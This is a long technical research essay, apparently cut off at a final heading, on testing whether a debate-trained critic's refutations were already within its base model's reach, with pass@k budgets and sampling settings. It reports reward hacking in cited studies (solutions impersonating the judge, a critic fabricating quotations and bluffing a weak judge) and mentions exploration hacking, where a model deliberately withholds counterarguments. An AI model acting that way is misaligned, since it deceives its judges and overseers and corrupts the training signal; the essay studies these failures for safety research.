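# Testing whether a trained debater's refutation was already within its base model's reach

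## Debate training and the question of where a refutation came from

Debate is a method of training AI systems on questions whose answers their overseers cannot easily check. One copy of a language model defends an answer, another copy attacks it, and a judge weaker than both picks the winner, which gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way for humans to supervise systems that know more than they do.

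A model trained this way will sometimes produce a refutation, meaning a valid argument in a debate that shows a specific claim or solution to be wrong. Training may have taught the model that argument, or the model could have made it before debate training if asked often enough, and training only made it do so more often. The debate transcript looks the same in both cases.

### How a debate trains a model

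Suppose a debater claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The claim holds for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 39, so anyone who tries the first dozen values will come away believing it. It fails at n = 40, because 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41². A judge who would never have thought of trying 40 can check this with one multiplication. (The polynomial is famous, and a real language model has very probably read about it. The example is useful because it is easy to check, and for the moment we can pretend that the model has to find the flaw itself.)

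In the original version of the game, both agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner, and the game is zero-sum. Recent experiments mostly use an asymmetric version, in which a generator writes a solution and a critic attacks it. They use a second language model as the judge because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply.

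A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is sampling, and it means that the same prompt usually yields a different critique each time. The probability of a whole text y in reply to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

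P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

So a critique that points to n = 40 has a nonzero probability even under a model that has never written one, though that probability may be extremely small.

Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities. The model samples several critiques of the same claim, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring critiques more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. After many thousands of rounds, the critic wins more often. The algorithm can only reward critiques that the model has sampled.

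In this report, the base model is the exact checkpoint (the saved set of weights) at which training on debates began, and the trained debater is the same model afterwards. Elsewhere, "base model" often means a model fresh from pretraining, before anyone has taught it to follow instructions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) started from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, taught it to imitate debates by humans and by GPT-4, and only then trained it on debates against itself. Someone who compared their final debater with the original Llama model would wrongly credit self-play with arguments that the model had learned from human transcripts.

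### Why honesty is supposed to win

The case for debate rests on one claim, which Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with an analogy from complexity theory. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that returns 1 if the first debater, Alice, should win. In a debate with one statement from each side, Alice has a winning answer to the question q exactly when

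∃x ∀y : H(q, x, y) = 1

that is, when there is some statement x that survives every possible reply y from her opponent, Bob. If Alice lies and a refutation exists, then some y defeats her, and she does better by telling the truth. Longer debates extend the argument. With a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks answers directly reaches the smaller-looking class NP.

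Their example also concerns primes. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for one of the two halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge never has to count the primes, but Bob has to know at every step which half has the false count.

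The "∀y" is the weak point because it has Bob consider every possible reply, whereas a trained critic produces only the replies it happens to sample. If none of those defeats Alice, her false answer wins and training rewards it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later made the theory less demanding. Where a suitable protocol exists, the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when it can only use strategies that run within a fixed time limit. But this result still concerns which strategies exist and does not establish that training will find them.

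Irving and colleagues warned that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute, and they suggested giving both players the same weights. That evens out their strength, but it also seems likely to give them the same blind spots, since a model that never produces n = 40 as a critic will probably not produce it as a generator either. They also described a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to point out lies for lack of practice, after which the first to lie again wins. Arnesen and colleagues expect debates between better models to give better verdicts as long as the ability to refute grows along with the ability to argue. In their experiment, on questions about short stories that the judge could not read, debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

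A flaw can stay hidden if the critic rarely samples its refutation. Suppose the critic mentions n = 40 once in a million attempts and samples 8,000 critiques of the polynomial claim during training. The chance that at least one of them contains the refutation is about 0.8 percent. Otherwise, the algorithm never has that critique to reward, and the generator can go on making the claim.

This gap appears in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, which is the most detailed attempt so far to use debate to argue that a system is safe. The argument requires training to have reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by playing differently. To support this, it also requires "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models are not missing out on high reward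 from strategies they have never tried. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues worry mainly about exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids certain good counterarguments so that training will not reinforce them. The same gap exists if a critic never comes up with the counterargument, even if it isn't avoiding it deliberately.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind, and they call the requirement a major gap. One of their early ideas is to sample a trusted model many times and keep the best result, which gives a lower bound on how much exploration a model should achieve with more training. Sampling a base model many times to see whether it produces a given refutation is nearly the same experiment, applied to a single argument.

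### A current training run

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of debate training with capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) Here too, the base model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning after pretraining.

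A single set of weights played both Alice and Bob under different prompts. Alice wrote a solution to a problem, and Bob read the problem and her solution and wrote a critique. Each could reason at length in private before giving a visible answer. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed frozen during training. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward r was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was 1 − r, so a six-to-two vote for Alice gave her 0.75 and him 0.25.

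Bob also had a word limit. In early runs without one, his critiques kept getting longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favored longer critiques. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over. This kept the game balanced, but they acknowledge that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic trained under such a limit has little incentive to learn those explanations.

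They compared debate with two alternatives. In the first, Alice faced the judge alone and learned to fool it. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or Bob. With Bob in the game, accuracy rose and stayed up. The second alternative replaced the judge with an answer key, as a rough ceiling.

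| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Alice and judge only | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge-only result and the ceiling, which is the 45 percent of the "performance gap" reported in the study. This figure is rough because the ceiling comes from a single run. The gain is also small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the finding that accuracy did not collapse.

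Some of Bob's critiques were good. In one debate, 65 percent of the way through training, Alice had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers x, y and z. Her answer required a certain cubic equation to have three positive roots. Bob pointed out that at her supposed minimum the cubic has only one real root, so no such x, y and z exist. The objection is correct, and the judge accepted it, but the transcript doesn't show whether Bob learned to make it during training or the model could already have written it at the start.

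The study's main measurements do not settle it either, because accuracy describes Alice's answers and the measure of judge performance describes how well the verdicts track the truth. Kenton and colleagues also played checkpoints from different stages of training against each other and found that Bob got better at beating a fixed Alice during roughly the first quarter of training. Several things could explain that. Early on, Bob often conceded that the solution was fine, and by the end he rarely did. A critic that stops conceding will voice more of the objections it already had, even if it learns no new ones. Bob also picked up tricks, such as quibbling about whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, and a critique can win this way without being a valid refutation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists preventing debaters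 from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

A side experiment addresses the question more directly. The researchers froze Alice and trained only Bob, using the true answers. When they rewarded Bob for correctly labelling her solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well, which they take as evidence that the model already had a latent ability to do so. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly, and they suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. This suggests that recognizing wrong solutions was not the main obstacle. However, a model can correctly label a solution as wrong without being able to explain the error. For example, it could label the claim about n² + n + 41 false without being able to produce the counterexample n = 40.

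What Bob learns in training matters for the tasks debate is meant for. Those tasks have no answer key, so the reason for trusting Alice is that Bob would have found any flaw in her answer. His training seems to matter little in competition mathematics, where an answer key can confirm that Alice is correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the study, that at deployment they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they mostly do not care what Bob does as long as Alice ends up correct. But they also describe the content of Bob's critiques as perhaps the most pressing limitation of the work, and they worry that restricting him may let subtle flaws through.

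### Two hypotheses

Let p₀ be the probability that the base model makes a particular refutation when asked to attack the claim, and let p₁ be the same probability for the trained debater. If p₁ is large, there are two explanations.

The first is sharpening, in which the argument was already within the base model's reach and training made it more frequent. Within reach means that p₀ was above a small threshold ε, chosen to fit a stated compute budget. Before training, perhaps one critique in 200 mentioned n = 40, while the rest conceded the claim or complained that it lacked a proof. The judge rewarded the critique that worked, and after training half of the critiques mention n = 40.

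The second is expansion, in which p₀ was below ε and training brought the argument into reach. This can happen even if the algorithm can only reward what the model samples, because rewards for one argument also change the probabilities of others. Suppose a base model tests n(n + 1) + 41 for n = 1 to 10, finds only primes and gives up. During training, it earns rewards on other claims for looking for values that make an expression factor. Applying that habit to n(n + 1) + 41 leads it to try n + 1 = 41, which gives n = 40. The model now finds the refutation often instead of practically never, although it was never rewarded for that particular critique.

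The value of debate as a safety method depends heavily on which of these is typical. If training only sharpens, debate can expose only flaws that were already within the base model's reach. Further training would expose those flaws more reliably and in fewer attempts, but a false answer whose flaw lies outside that set would survive however long the debaters trained. If training expands reach, the set can grow, and there is some reason to hope that a stronger critic will catch what a weaker one missed. Both explanations fit the same large p₁, so telling them apart requires estimating p₀ from the base model.

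## Why "never samples" needs a compute budget and stated conditions

The simplest way to estimate p₀ is to sample many critiques from the base model and count how many make the refutation. A count of zero doesn't show that the model never makes the refutation or that training must have supplied it. Zero out of a million is much stronger evidence that the refutation is rare than zero out of 100, and either result could change with the prompt, the sampling settings or the permitted length.

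### Every text has a positive probability

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token, and therefore every text, gets a positive probability, even a page of random characters. (A computer may round an extremely small one to zero.)

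Let p be the probability that a single attempt makes the target refutation. The probability that at least one of k independent attempts makes it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For any positive p, pass@k tends to 1 as k grows. If p is one in a million, pass@k is about 0.1 percent for a thousand attempts, 63 percent for a million and 99.995 percent for ten million. With unlimited attempts, the base model would produce every possible argument.

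Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with trained ones on mathematics, code and images. They concede that if k, the number of attempts per problem, were astronomically large, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce correct reasoning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, producing one particular 20-token sentence this way would take about 10^100 attempts. They reply that the base models they tested succeeded with k = 128 or 1,024, which is a good reply because it specifies a budget that is practical to run.

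Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, use a definition that has no budget in it. Their models answer questions with the help of a search tool, and a problem lies inside a model's "capability boundary" if

lim (k → ∞) PASS@(k, T) > 0

where T is the maximum number of rounds of tool use in each attempt. Training expands the boundary if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model cannot solve at any sampling budget. But under softmax the limit is 1 for every problem whose answer fits within the length limit, since the model can always guess. Both boundaries then contain all such problems, and no training could expand either.

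Their argument about tool use has the same problem. They say that finding the nationality of a film's director takes two searches, and that no amount of resampling with one search can make up for the missing second search. But their base model answered 67 of 100 such questions at least once in 64 attempts with one search, and 3 with no search.

Zhai and colleagues measured success within 64 attempts, and their finding of a small expansion holds for that budget. The budget is smaller than the one in training, where the model had 80 attempts at each problem (8 at a time, 10 times over). Suppose a base model solves some problem once in 100 attempts on average. It would fail all 64 test attempts 53 percent of the time and so appear unable to solve the problem, although 80 attempts in training would more likely than not include a success.

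Top-p sampling is one common way to make a text's probability exactly zero. The software ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the smallest top group whose probabilities add up to at least a cut-off such as 0.95, and discards the rest. A text that needs a discarded token will not appear in any number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues sampled with a cut-off of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Temperature alone never removes a token, but it can push one past the cut-off. Suppose that after "take n =" the model gives "1" a probability of 90 percent and "40" the other 10 percent. At temperature 1 both survive. At temperature 0.6 the probability of "40" falls to 2.5 percent and "1" fills the 95 percent by itself, so the software discards "40" and can no longer sample it (assuming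 that it applies the temperature first, as is usual).

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how much ordinary writing such cut-offs exclude. They went through human-written texts and checked, token by token, whether the software would have discarded the writer's choice. Averaged over five open models, a cut-off of 0.95 excludes 3.9 percent of the tokens, and a cut-off of 0.9 excludes 8 percent. If exclusions were independent, only about 2 percent of 100-token passages would survive the 0.95 cut-off intact. They may well not be independent, as Garcés Arias and colleagues point out. Also, a refutation can take many wordings, and it stays possible as long as one of them survives. (The model could write "forty", or "one less than 41".)

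So reach depends on both the model and how it is sampled, and training may sample differently from the test. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on samples from slightly outdated copies of the model, uses temperature 1 and a cut-off of 1, which means no truncation. If a tester then sampled the base model with a cut-off of 0.95, the test could never produce some critiques that were possible at the start of training, and training would appear to have expanded the model's reach.

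### Can training leave the base model's support?

The closest existing definition to reach comes from Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer. They begin with a model's support, the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Since softmax puts every answer in that set, they replace it with the empirical support,

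supp_ε(q) = { correct y : q(y | x) > ε }

where q is the base model, x the problem and ε a small threshold. Besides expansion, they track shrinkage, where training pushes a correct answer from above ε to below it. Wu and colleagues count all reasoning that ends in the same answer as one item, which would not work for debate, where the reasoning is what the judge has to assess.

They also try to prove, in their first theorem, that the trained model's support is a subset of the base model's. The proof is by induction. The two models are identical at the start of training. If a correct answer has probability zero at some later point, the model will not sample it, so it contributes nothing to the next update and its probability stays at zero.

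For a softmax model, this is true but uninformative, because both models give every answer a nonzero probability. The last step of the proof would be wrong even if some answers could have zero probability. An answer that contributes nothing to an update can still change in probability, because all answers depend on the same weights. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90, 9.99 and 0.01 percent. The model samples the first, gets a low reward, and the update lowers that token's logit by 1. The probability of the third token, which the model has never sampled, more than doubles to 0.023 percent. However, this effect usually does little for rare tokens. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) finds that the updates mostly push probability towards whichever token was already the most likely.

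Shared weights also connect one prompt to another, and this is the more promising route to expansion. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyse a simplified model that first picks a strategy z from a fixed list and then carries it out. After training on prompts x₁, x₂, …, the probability of choosing z on a new prompt x′ is

π(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × [π(z | x₁) / π₀(z | x₁)]^c₁ × [π(z | x₂) / π₀(z | x₂)]^c₂ × …

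where π₀ is the model before training and cᵢ measures how much the features of x′ overlap with those of xᵢ. This puts numbers on the factoring habit that carried over to the polynomial. Let z be that habit, and suppose training on three other claims raises its frequency from 1 percent to 50 percent on each. That multiplies the odds by 99 each time. If each overlap is 0.5, the odds of using the strategy on n² + n + 41 grow by a factor of 99^1.5, or about 985. An approach the model took once in a million attempts now turns up about once in a thousand, without any training on the polynomial. The numbers are invented, and real networks are messier.

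Wu and colleagues also describe training as learning from the base model's samples. That is true only of the first update. Later samples come from the partly trained model, so learning one step of an argument can make the model reach the next step more often. Suppose a refutation needs an opening move that the base model makes once in a thousand attempts, and a second move that follows the first once in a thousand times. The full argument then has a probability of one in a million. If the opening move wins some debates by itself, training may raise its frequency to one half. The full argument would then appear once in 2,000 attempts, often enough to be rewarded itself.

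Some training methods do have the limit that Wu and colleagues describe. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyses methods that sample once from a fixed model and then train only on the stored samples. If those samples miss a set A of useful answers, any method confined to them falls short of the best achievable objective by at least β ln(1/(1 − P(A))), where P(A) is the probability that the ideal trained model would give to A and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the fixed model. More passes over the same samples do not help. Debate training keeps drawing fresh critiques from the current model, so it is not confined to a stored set.

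The second theorem in *The Invisible Leash?* concerns the empirical support, so it at least has something to say about softmax models. The reasoning is that a model will not sample an answer with probability below ε, so no reward can raise it directly, and only penalties on other answers can affect it. Wu and colleagues show that K such updates multiply the probability of a text of T tokens by at most

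exp(2ηTK)

where η is the size of the update to the logits. They then argue that ε times any finite number is still negligible as ε goes to zero. But ε doesn't go to zero in a real training run, where the number of samples fixes it, and the finite number can be enormous. With a logit step of 0.01, a text of 200 tokens and 500 updates, the factor is exp(2000), a number with 869 digits. To keep it below 10, the step would have to be about 0.00001. The true increase is probably far smaller than the bound, but the bound doesn't rule out expansion.

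Another result in the same appendix suggests the opposite. Wu and colleagues derive what training would converge to with perfect optimisation and no penalty for drifting, which is the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers and rescaled to add up to 1. If all the correct answers together had a probability of one in a billion, the ideal trained model would give them a probability of 1, which crosses any threshold one might choose. In practice, the obstacle is that the algorithm has to find those answers by sampling, and how hard that is depends on the compute budget. Wu and colleagues' experiments, in which trained models lost access to more solutions than they gained, are therefore better evidence than their theorems that training stays within the base model's reach.

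### Turning a number of attempts into a threshold

Suppose the base model makes k independent attempts and none contains the refutation. How large could p still be? The probability of k misses is (1 − p)^k. Choose a small number ζ, say 0.05, and keep every value of p under which k misses would have at least that probability:

(1 − p)^k ≥ ζ

Taking logarithms gives k ln(1 − p) ≥ ln ζ. Since ln(1 − p) is never larger than −p, it follows that −kp ≥ ln ζ, and so

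p ≤ −ln ζ / k

With ζ = 0.05, the numerator is 2.996, so the limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Wu and colleagues give the same formula but write the first inequality backwards. As written, (1 − p)^k ≤ ζ holds for the values of p that k misses would rule out, and their next line does not follow from it.

The same number, −ln ζ / k, can serve as the threshold ε. An argument with exactly that probability has at least a 95 percent chance of appearing in k attempts, so "within reach" means that k attempts would almost certainly produce it.

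| Budget | Attempts (k) | Threshold (ε) | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base samples per question in Cheng and colleagues' comparison | 16 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Test attempts in Zhai and colleagues | 64 | 0.047 | 21 |
| 16 critiques at each of 20 visits to a claim | 320 | 0.009 | 107 |
| Largest mathematics budget in Wu and colleagues | 8,192 | 0.00037 | 2,700 |
| A billion tokens at 2,000 per attempt | 500,000 | 0.000006 | 167,000 |

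The top row shows how little a small sample can exclude. Cheng and colleagues sorted solutions by their general approach and found that 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses took a route absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search. That is a real change in behavior. But a base model that used binary search once in every six attempts could easily have missed it 16 times in a row. (The exact limit for 16 attempts is 0.17, since the formula is a little loose for small k.)

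The right budget depends on the question. For explaining how training produced the refutation, the natural budget is the number of samples the training run drew. If p₀ is above the threshold this budget sets, the run probably sampled the refutation early and could reward it directly, so sharpening is the obvious explanation. That number can be counted per problem or in total. Cheng and colleagues drew 16 responses each time they visited a problem and visited each of their 48,000 problems about twice, which makes some 34 responses per problem and 1.6 million in total. The per-problem count is appropriate for an argument that works against only one claim, while the total is appropriate for a habit of argument that works against many. In debate the count per claim may be even smaller, because the critic faces a newly written solution each time and may see a particular error only once.

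A user deciding whether debate training is worth paying for has a different budget in mind: how many critiques of an important answer they could afford to buy from the untrained model. In a 2026 study, the research group Arcadia Alignment made about 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 per question for about $500, or about one cent per call. At that rate, 320 attempts cost $3 and 8,192 cost about $80. The study's replies were short and had no hidden reasoning, and longer ones would cost more. The user also has to recognize the right critique among thousands of bad ones. This is easy if the critique says to try n = 40, but much harder if it concerns a subtle gap in a long proof.

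Claiming that training created an argument requires the largest budget, as much as a determined search could spend. Half a million attempts would cost around $4,800 at the same price. A laboratory could afford a thousand times that, but even then it would only lower the threshold.

Suppose the base model points to n = 40 once in 20,000 attempts. The chance of seeing this refutation is 1.6 percent in 320 attempts, 34 percent in 8,192, and nearly 100 percent in 500,000. If training makes the refutation common, that counts as expansion under the first two budgets, where it was out of reach, and as sharpening under the third, where it was within reach. A report of expansion is therefore hard to interpret without its budget.

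### What the base model has to work with

An attempt also needs a definition, including which checkpoint is sampled. Here it is the one where debate training began, but published studies start from very different models. Wu and colleagues' main base model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. Their results show what reinforcement learning adds to a model already trained this way, and might differ for a model that has only been pretrained. Yue and colleagues used purely pretrained models for mathematics and instruction-tuned ones for code and images, and compared each trained model with its own starting point.

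The tester should also give the base model the same transcript the trained debater saw, up to the point where it made the refutation, and have the base model continue from there. The exact text matters because a critic can directly check a false step that Alice wrote out, but if she skipped the step, the critic must first notice that something is missing. If the base model instead debated against itself, it would produce different solutions with different errors, so the test would not be about the same refutation.

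p₀ depends as much on the instructions as on the transcript. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbids the critic to concede and tells it to trace the program on small inputs and edge cases, then give a concrete input on which the program fails. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Bob often conceded early in training, so a prompt like this could have raised his rate of refutations before any training. It makes sense to measure p₀ twice, once with the exact prompt used in training and once with the best general prompt the tester can find. The first measurement shows what training changed, and the second shows whether a better prompt could have produced the same change. A prompt that suggests looking for values that make an expression factor goes too far, because it supplies half of the argument.

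Worked examples in the prompt raise a similar problem. Testers often include them because pretrained models tend to ramble without them. Yue and colleagues left them out to keep the comparison equal and found that the base models still produced well-formatted, correct solutions when sampled enough times. In a debate test, examples about unrelated claims could show the base model what a critique looks like without revealing the refutation.

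The natural default temperature is the one used in training. Lower temperatures make rare critiques rarer, while higher ones make the model more likely to try unusual approaches but also introduce mistakes into long calculations. Zhai and colleagues tested only at 0.7 and call a temperature sweep one of the most important follow-ups. They worry that training makes a model's output less varied, which by itself could improve results for one attempt and worsen them for 64. If a tester tries several temperatures and reports the best, all the attempts count towards the budget.

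Length limits can change how much thinking each model gets. If the trained debater reasons for 10,000 tokens before it speaks and the base model has to stop after 1,000, any difference between them may come only from the extra computation. The limit on the visible speech also matters, because a base model that has never practised under a word limit like Bob's will often exceed it.

Tools can matter more than any of these settings. With a Python interpreter, a model could test the first hundred values of n² + n + 41 in one call and find the counterexample n = 40. Without the interpreter, it has to do the arithmetic in text or notice the factorisation. If the trained debater had no tools, giving them to the base model tests a more generous notion of reach.

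### When a format failure looks like a missing ability

Automatic graders usually look for an answer in a fixed place, such as between two tags, and mark it wrong if it isn't there. A base model that has not learned the format will fail even when its answer is correct. Wu and colleagues had this problem with a set of puzzles called Reasoning Gym, because the trained model had been trained on the format and the base model had not. To make the comparison fair, they rewrote the prompts and repaired the base model's answers, such as by converting fractions into the expected notation and removing the spaces from palindromes written as "k h g a g h k". They still attribute some of the few expansions they found to the trained model following the format better.

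Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured the effect by grading every answer in two ways. The strict grade required the correct answer in the expected format, and the lenient grade required only the correct answer. A short run of reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model raised the strict grade a lot and the lenient grade much less. Without further training, they also raised the base model's strict accuracy from 5 to 19 percent, about the same as the trained model's, by adding a few internal directions associated with formatting to its activations. Longer training also improved the reasoning, raising lenient accuracy from 30 to 41 percent after 2,000 further steps.

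A base critic can find the counterexample and still fail on form. It may leave the counterexample in its private reasoning, bury it under five false objections, exceed the word limit, or mention it and then concede anyway. Suppose one base critique in 50 points to n = 40, but nine in ten of those exceed the word limit and don't count. The measured rate is then one in 500, and training that taught the critic only to be brief would raise it tenfold. So a tester should record separately how often the argument appears anywhere in the output and how often it appears in a valid speech. The first rate is the relevant one for deciding whether the argument was within reach.

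### Best-of-N debate as a search over the base model

So far every attempt has been independent, with nobody choosing among them, but a search can choose which continuations to try. For example, *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists distinct continuations one by one instead of sampling at random, so a critic that nearly always concedes would not waste thousands of attempts on the same concession. The formula for zero hits assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply to such a search, and the budget is better stated in tokens or money.

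The most common search is best-of-N, in which the model makes N attempts and a scorer picks one. In a debate the judge can be the scorer, so best-of-N imitates training by favoring the critiques that win. But it doesn't change the weights, and it can only select from critiques the model has already produced. A critique with probability p appears among N attempts with probability at most Np, so best-of-10 can make any critique at most ten times as frequent. Yue and colleagues prefer pass@k for measuring what a model can do, because the scorer may overlook a correct solution. In debate, if pass@k is high but best-of-N is low, meaning the refutation is often among the attempts but the judge rarely picks it, the problem lies with the judge rather than the critic.

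Arcadia Alignment's study used best-of-N as a low-compute substitute for debate training. Its main experiments covered 28 programming, formal-proof and grid-puzzle questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly between 5 and 60 percent of the time. For each question, the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and, in one version, 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker open model then judged each debate by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

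From these fixed pools, the researchers could calculate how a more selective player would do without sampling again. If a pool of N texts is ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the probability that best-of-n picks the text with rank r is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The top critique out of 50 has a 2 percent chance of being selected when n = 1 and an 18 percent chance when n = 10. The researchers used this formula to work out how each solution would fare against a selective critic, then applied it again to a proposer choosing the solution that fared best.

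When the proposer optimised against the judge alone, it won more often on the programming questions, but its accuracy fell. Adding a critic removed this effect. Having the critic use the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made no clear difference to the proposer's accuracy. The researchers call this a null result on self-play and say it doesn't settle whether optimising the critic helps, because their estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger.

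The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, a more selective critic helped, apparently because the better critiques contained numerical counterexamples. One question asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The proposed solution used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which was fitted to a single example. In a weak critique, the critic tried small cases, decided that the formula was "accidentally correct" on all of them, and insisted that it must fail somewhere. The judge still gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being right. In a strong critique, the critic claimed that for N = 2 and M = 1 the true answer is 4 while the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

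The true answer is 5. The first step reaches one of the two end points, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. So the strong critique picked an input on which the formula does fail, but gave the wrong value for it. The weak critique tried the same input and miscalculated the answer as 6, which made the formula look right. The refutation was within reach of a pool of 50 critiques in the sense that one of them pointed to a real counterexample, but none of the arithmetic quoted here is correct.

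On another question, even the most convincing critique contained no working counterexample, and the researchers describe finding one as out of reach for the best-of-10 critic. The budget is again small, since even if all 50 critiques of a solution had failed to find a counterexample, the model might still find one in 6 percent of its attempts. Sonnet 4.6 also had its reasoning turned off, so it had to start listing flaws before looking for any. And because best-of-N never changes the weights, the critic can't use what it gets right on one question to do better on the next. Training would be most likely to bring a new refutation into reach through that kind of carryover.

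## Deciding when two refutations make the same argument

A sample of 10,000 critiques of the claim about n² + n + 41 will include some that use n = 40, some that use n = 41, some with wrong arithmetic, and many whose only objection is the missing proof. Before counting, the tester needs a rule for which of these make the target refutation. All the texts that satisfy the rule form an argument group. The matcher is the person, program or other language model that applies the rule.

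### Critiques that win without refuting anything

A critique that wins by misleading the judge is not a refutation, even if it is new, and training can produce many such critiques. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob, the critic, learned to bluff by routinely fabricating quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. These tactics easily swayed the judge. Bob's valid critiques were mostly about copying mistakes.

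Telling the critic, Bob, to be honest did not help. In the main experiment, with the stronger judge, one version of Bob's prompt said to confirm correct solutions and another said to make the strongest case against them. After training, Bob attacked and nitpicked just as much under either prompt. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the generator's accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques.

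If a tester chose one of Bob's fabricated quotations as the target, the base model might never produce it in a million attempts. That would be evidence that training taught the model to misquote Alice, but not that debate uncovers new flaws.

An objection can be true without refuting the answer. Bob's better strategy against the stronger judge was to point out steps that Alice really had skipped. A skipped step shows that her proof is incomplete, but her answer may still be right. So the tester should write down exactly which claim the critique is supposed to refute.

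Checking validity is easiest when a program can do it. For the polynomial, the program evaluates the formula at the critic's value and looks for factors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and grid puzzles, where correctness is also easy to check automatically. A critic can name an input on which a program fails, and the tester can run the program on that input. In competition mathematics, an answer key can confirm that Alice is wrong, but someone still has to check that Bob's reason is correct.

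The judge's verdict is a poor substitute for such checks. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a debater with a weaker judge. In three of them, debate gave more accurate verdicts than letting the proposer argue alone. In the other two, the judges verified much less once a critic had spoken and treated the critique as testimony to summarise.

Some critiques are partly right, like the one in Arcadia Alignment's study that gave a real counterexample but the wrong value for it. Strictly, this is not a refutation, but a base model that often produced it would need only better arithmetic to produce a valid one. It therefore makes sense to record separately whether a critique points to a real failure and whether its reasoning is correct.

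Another check, used in computer security, is to correct the flaw and see whether the critic still reports it. In a debate test, this means changing the claim to "prime for every n from 0 to 39". A critic that makes the same objection to both versions is probably not responding to the flaw. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, had a language model look for flaws in 50 functions with known vulnerabilities, and then in the patched versions. Their method correctly explained 39 of the vulnerabilities, but in six of those cases it also reported the flaw after the patch had removed it.

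### The same words, the same counterexample or the same type of argument

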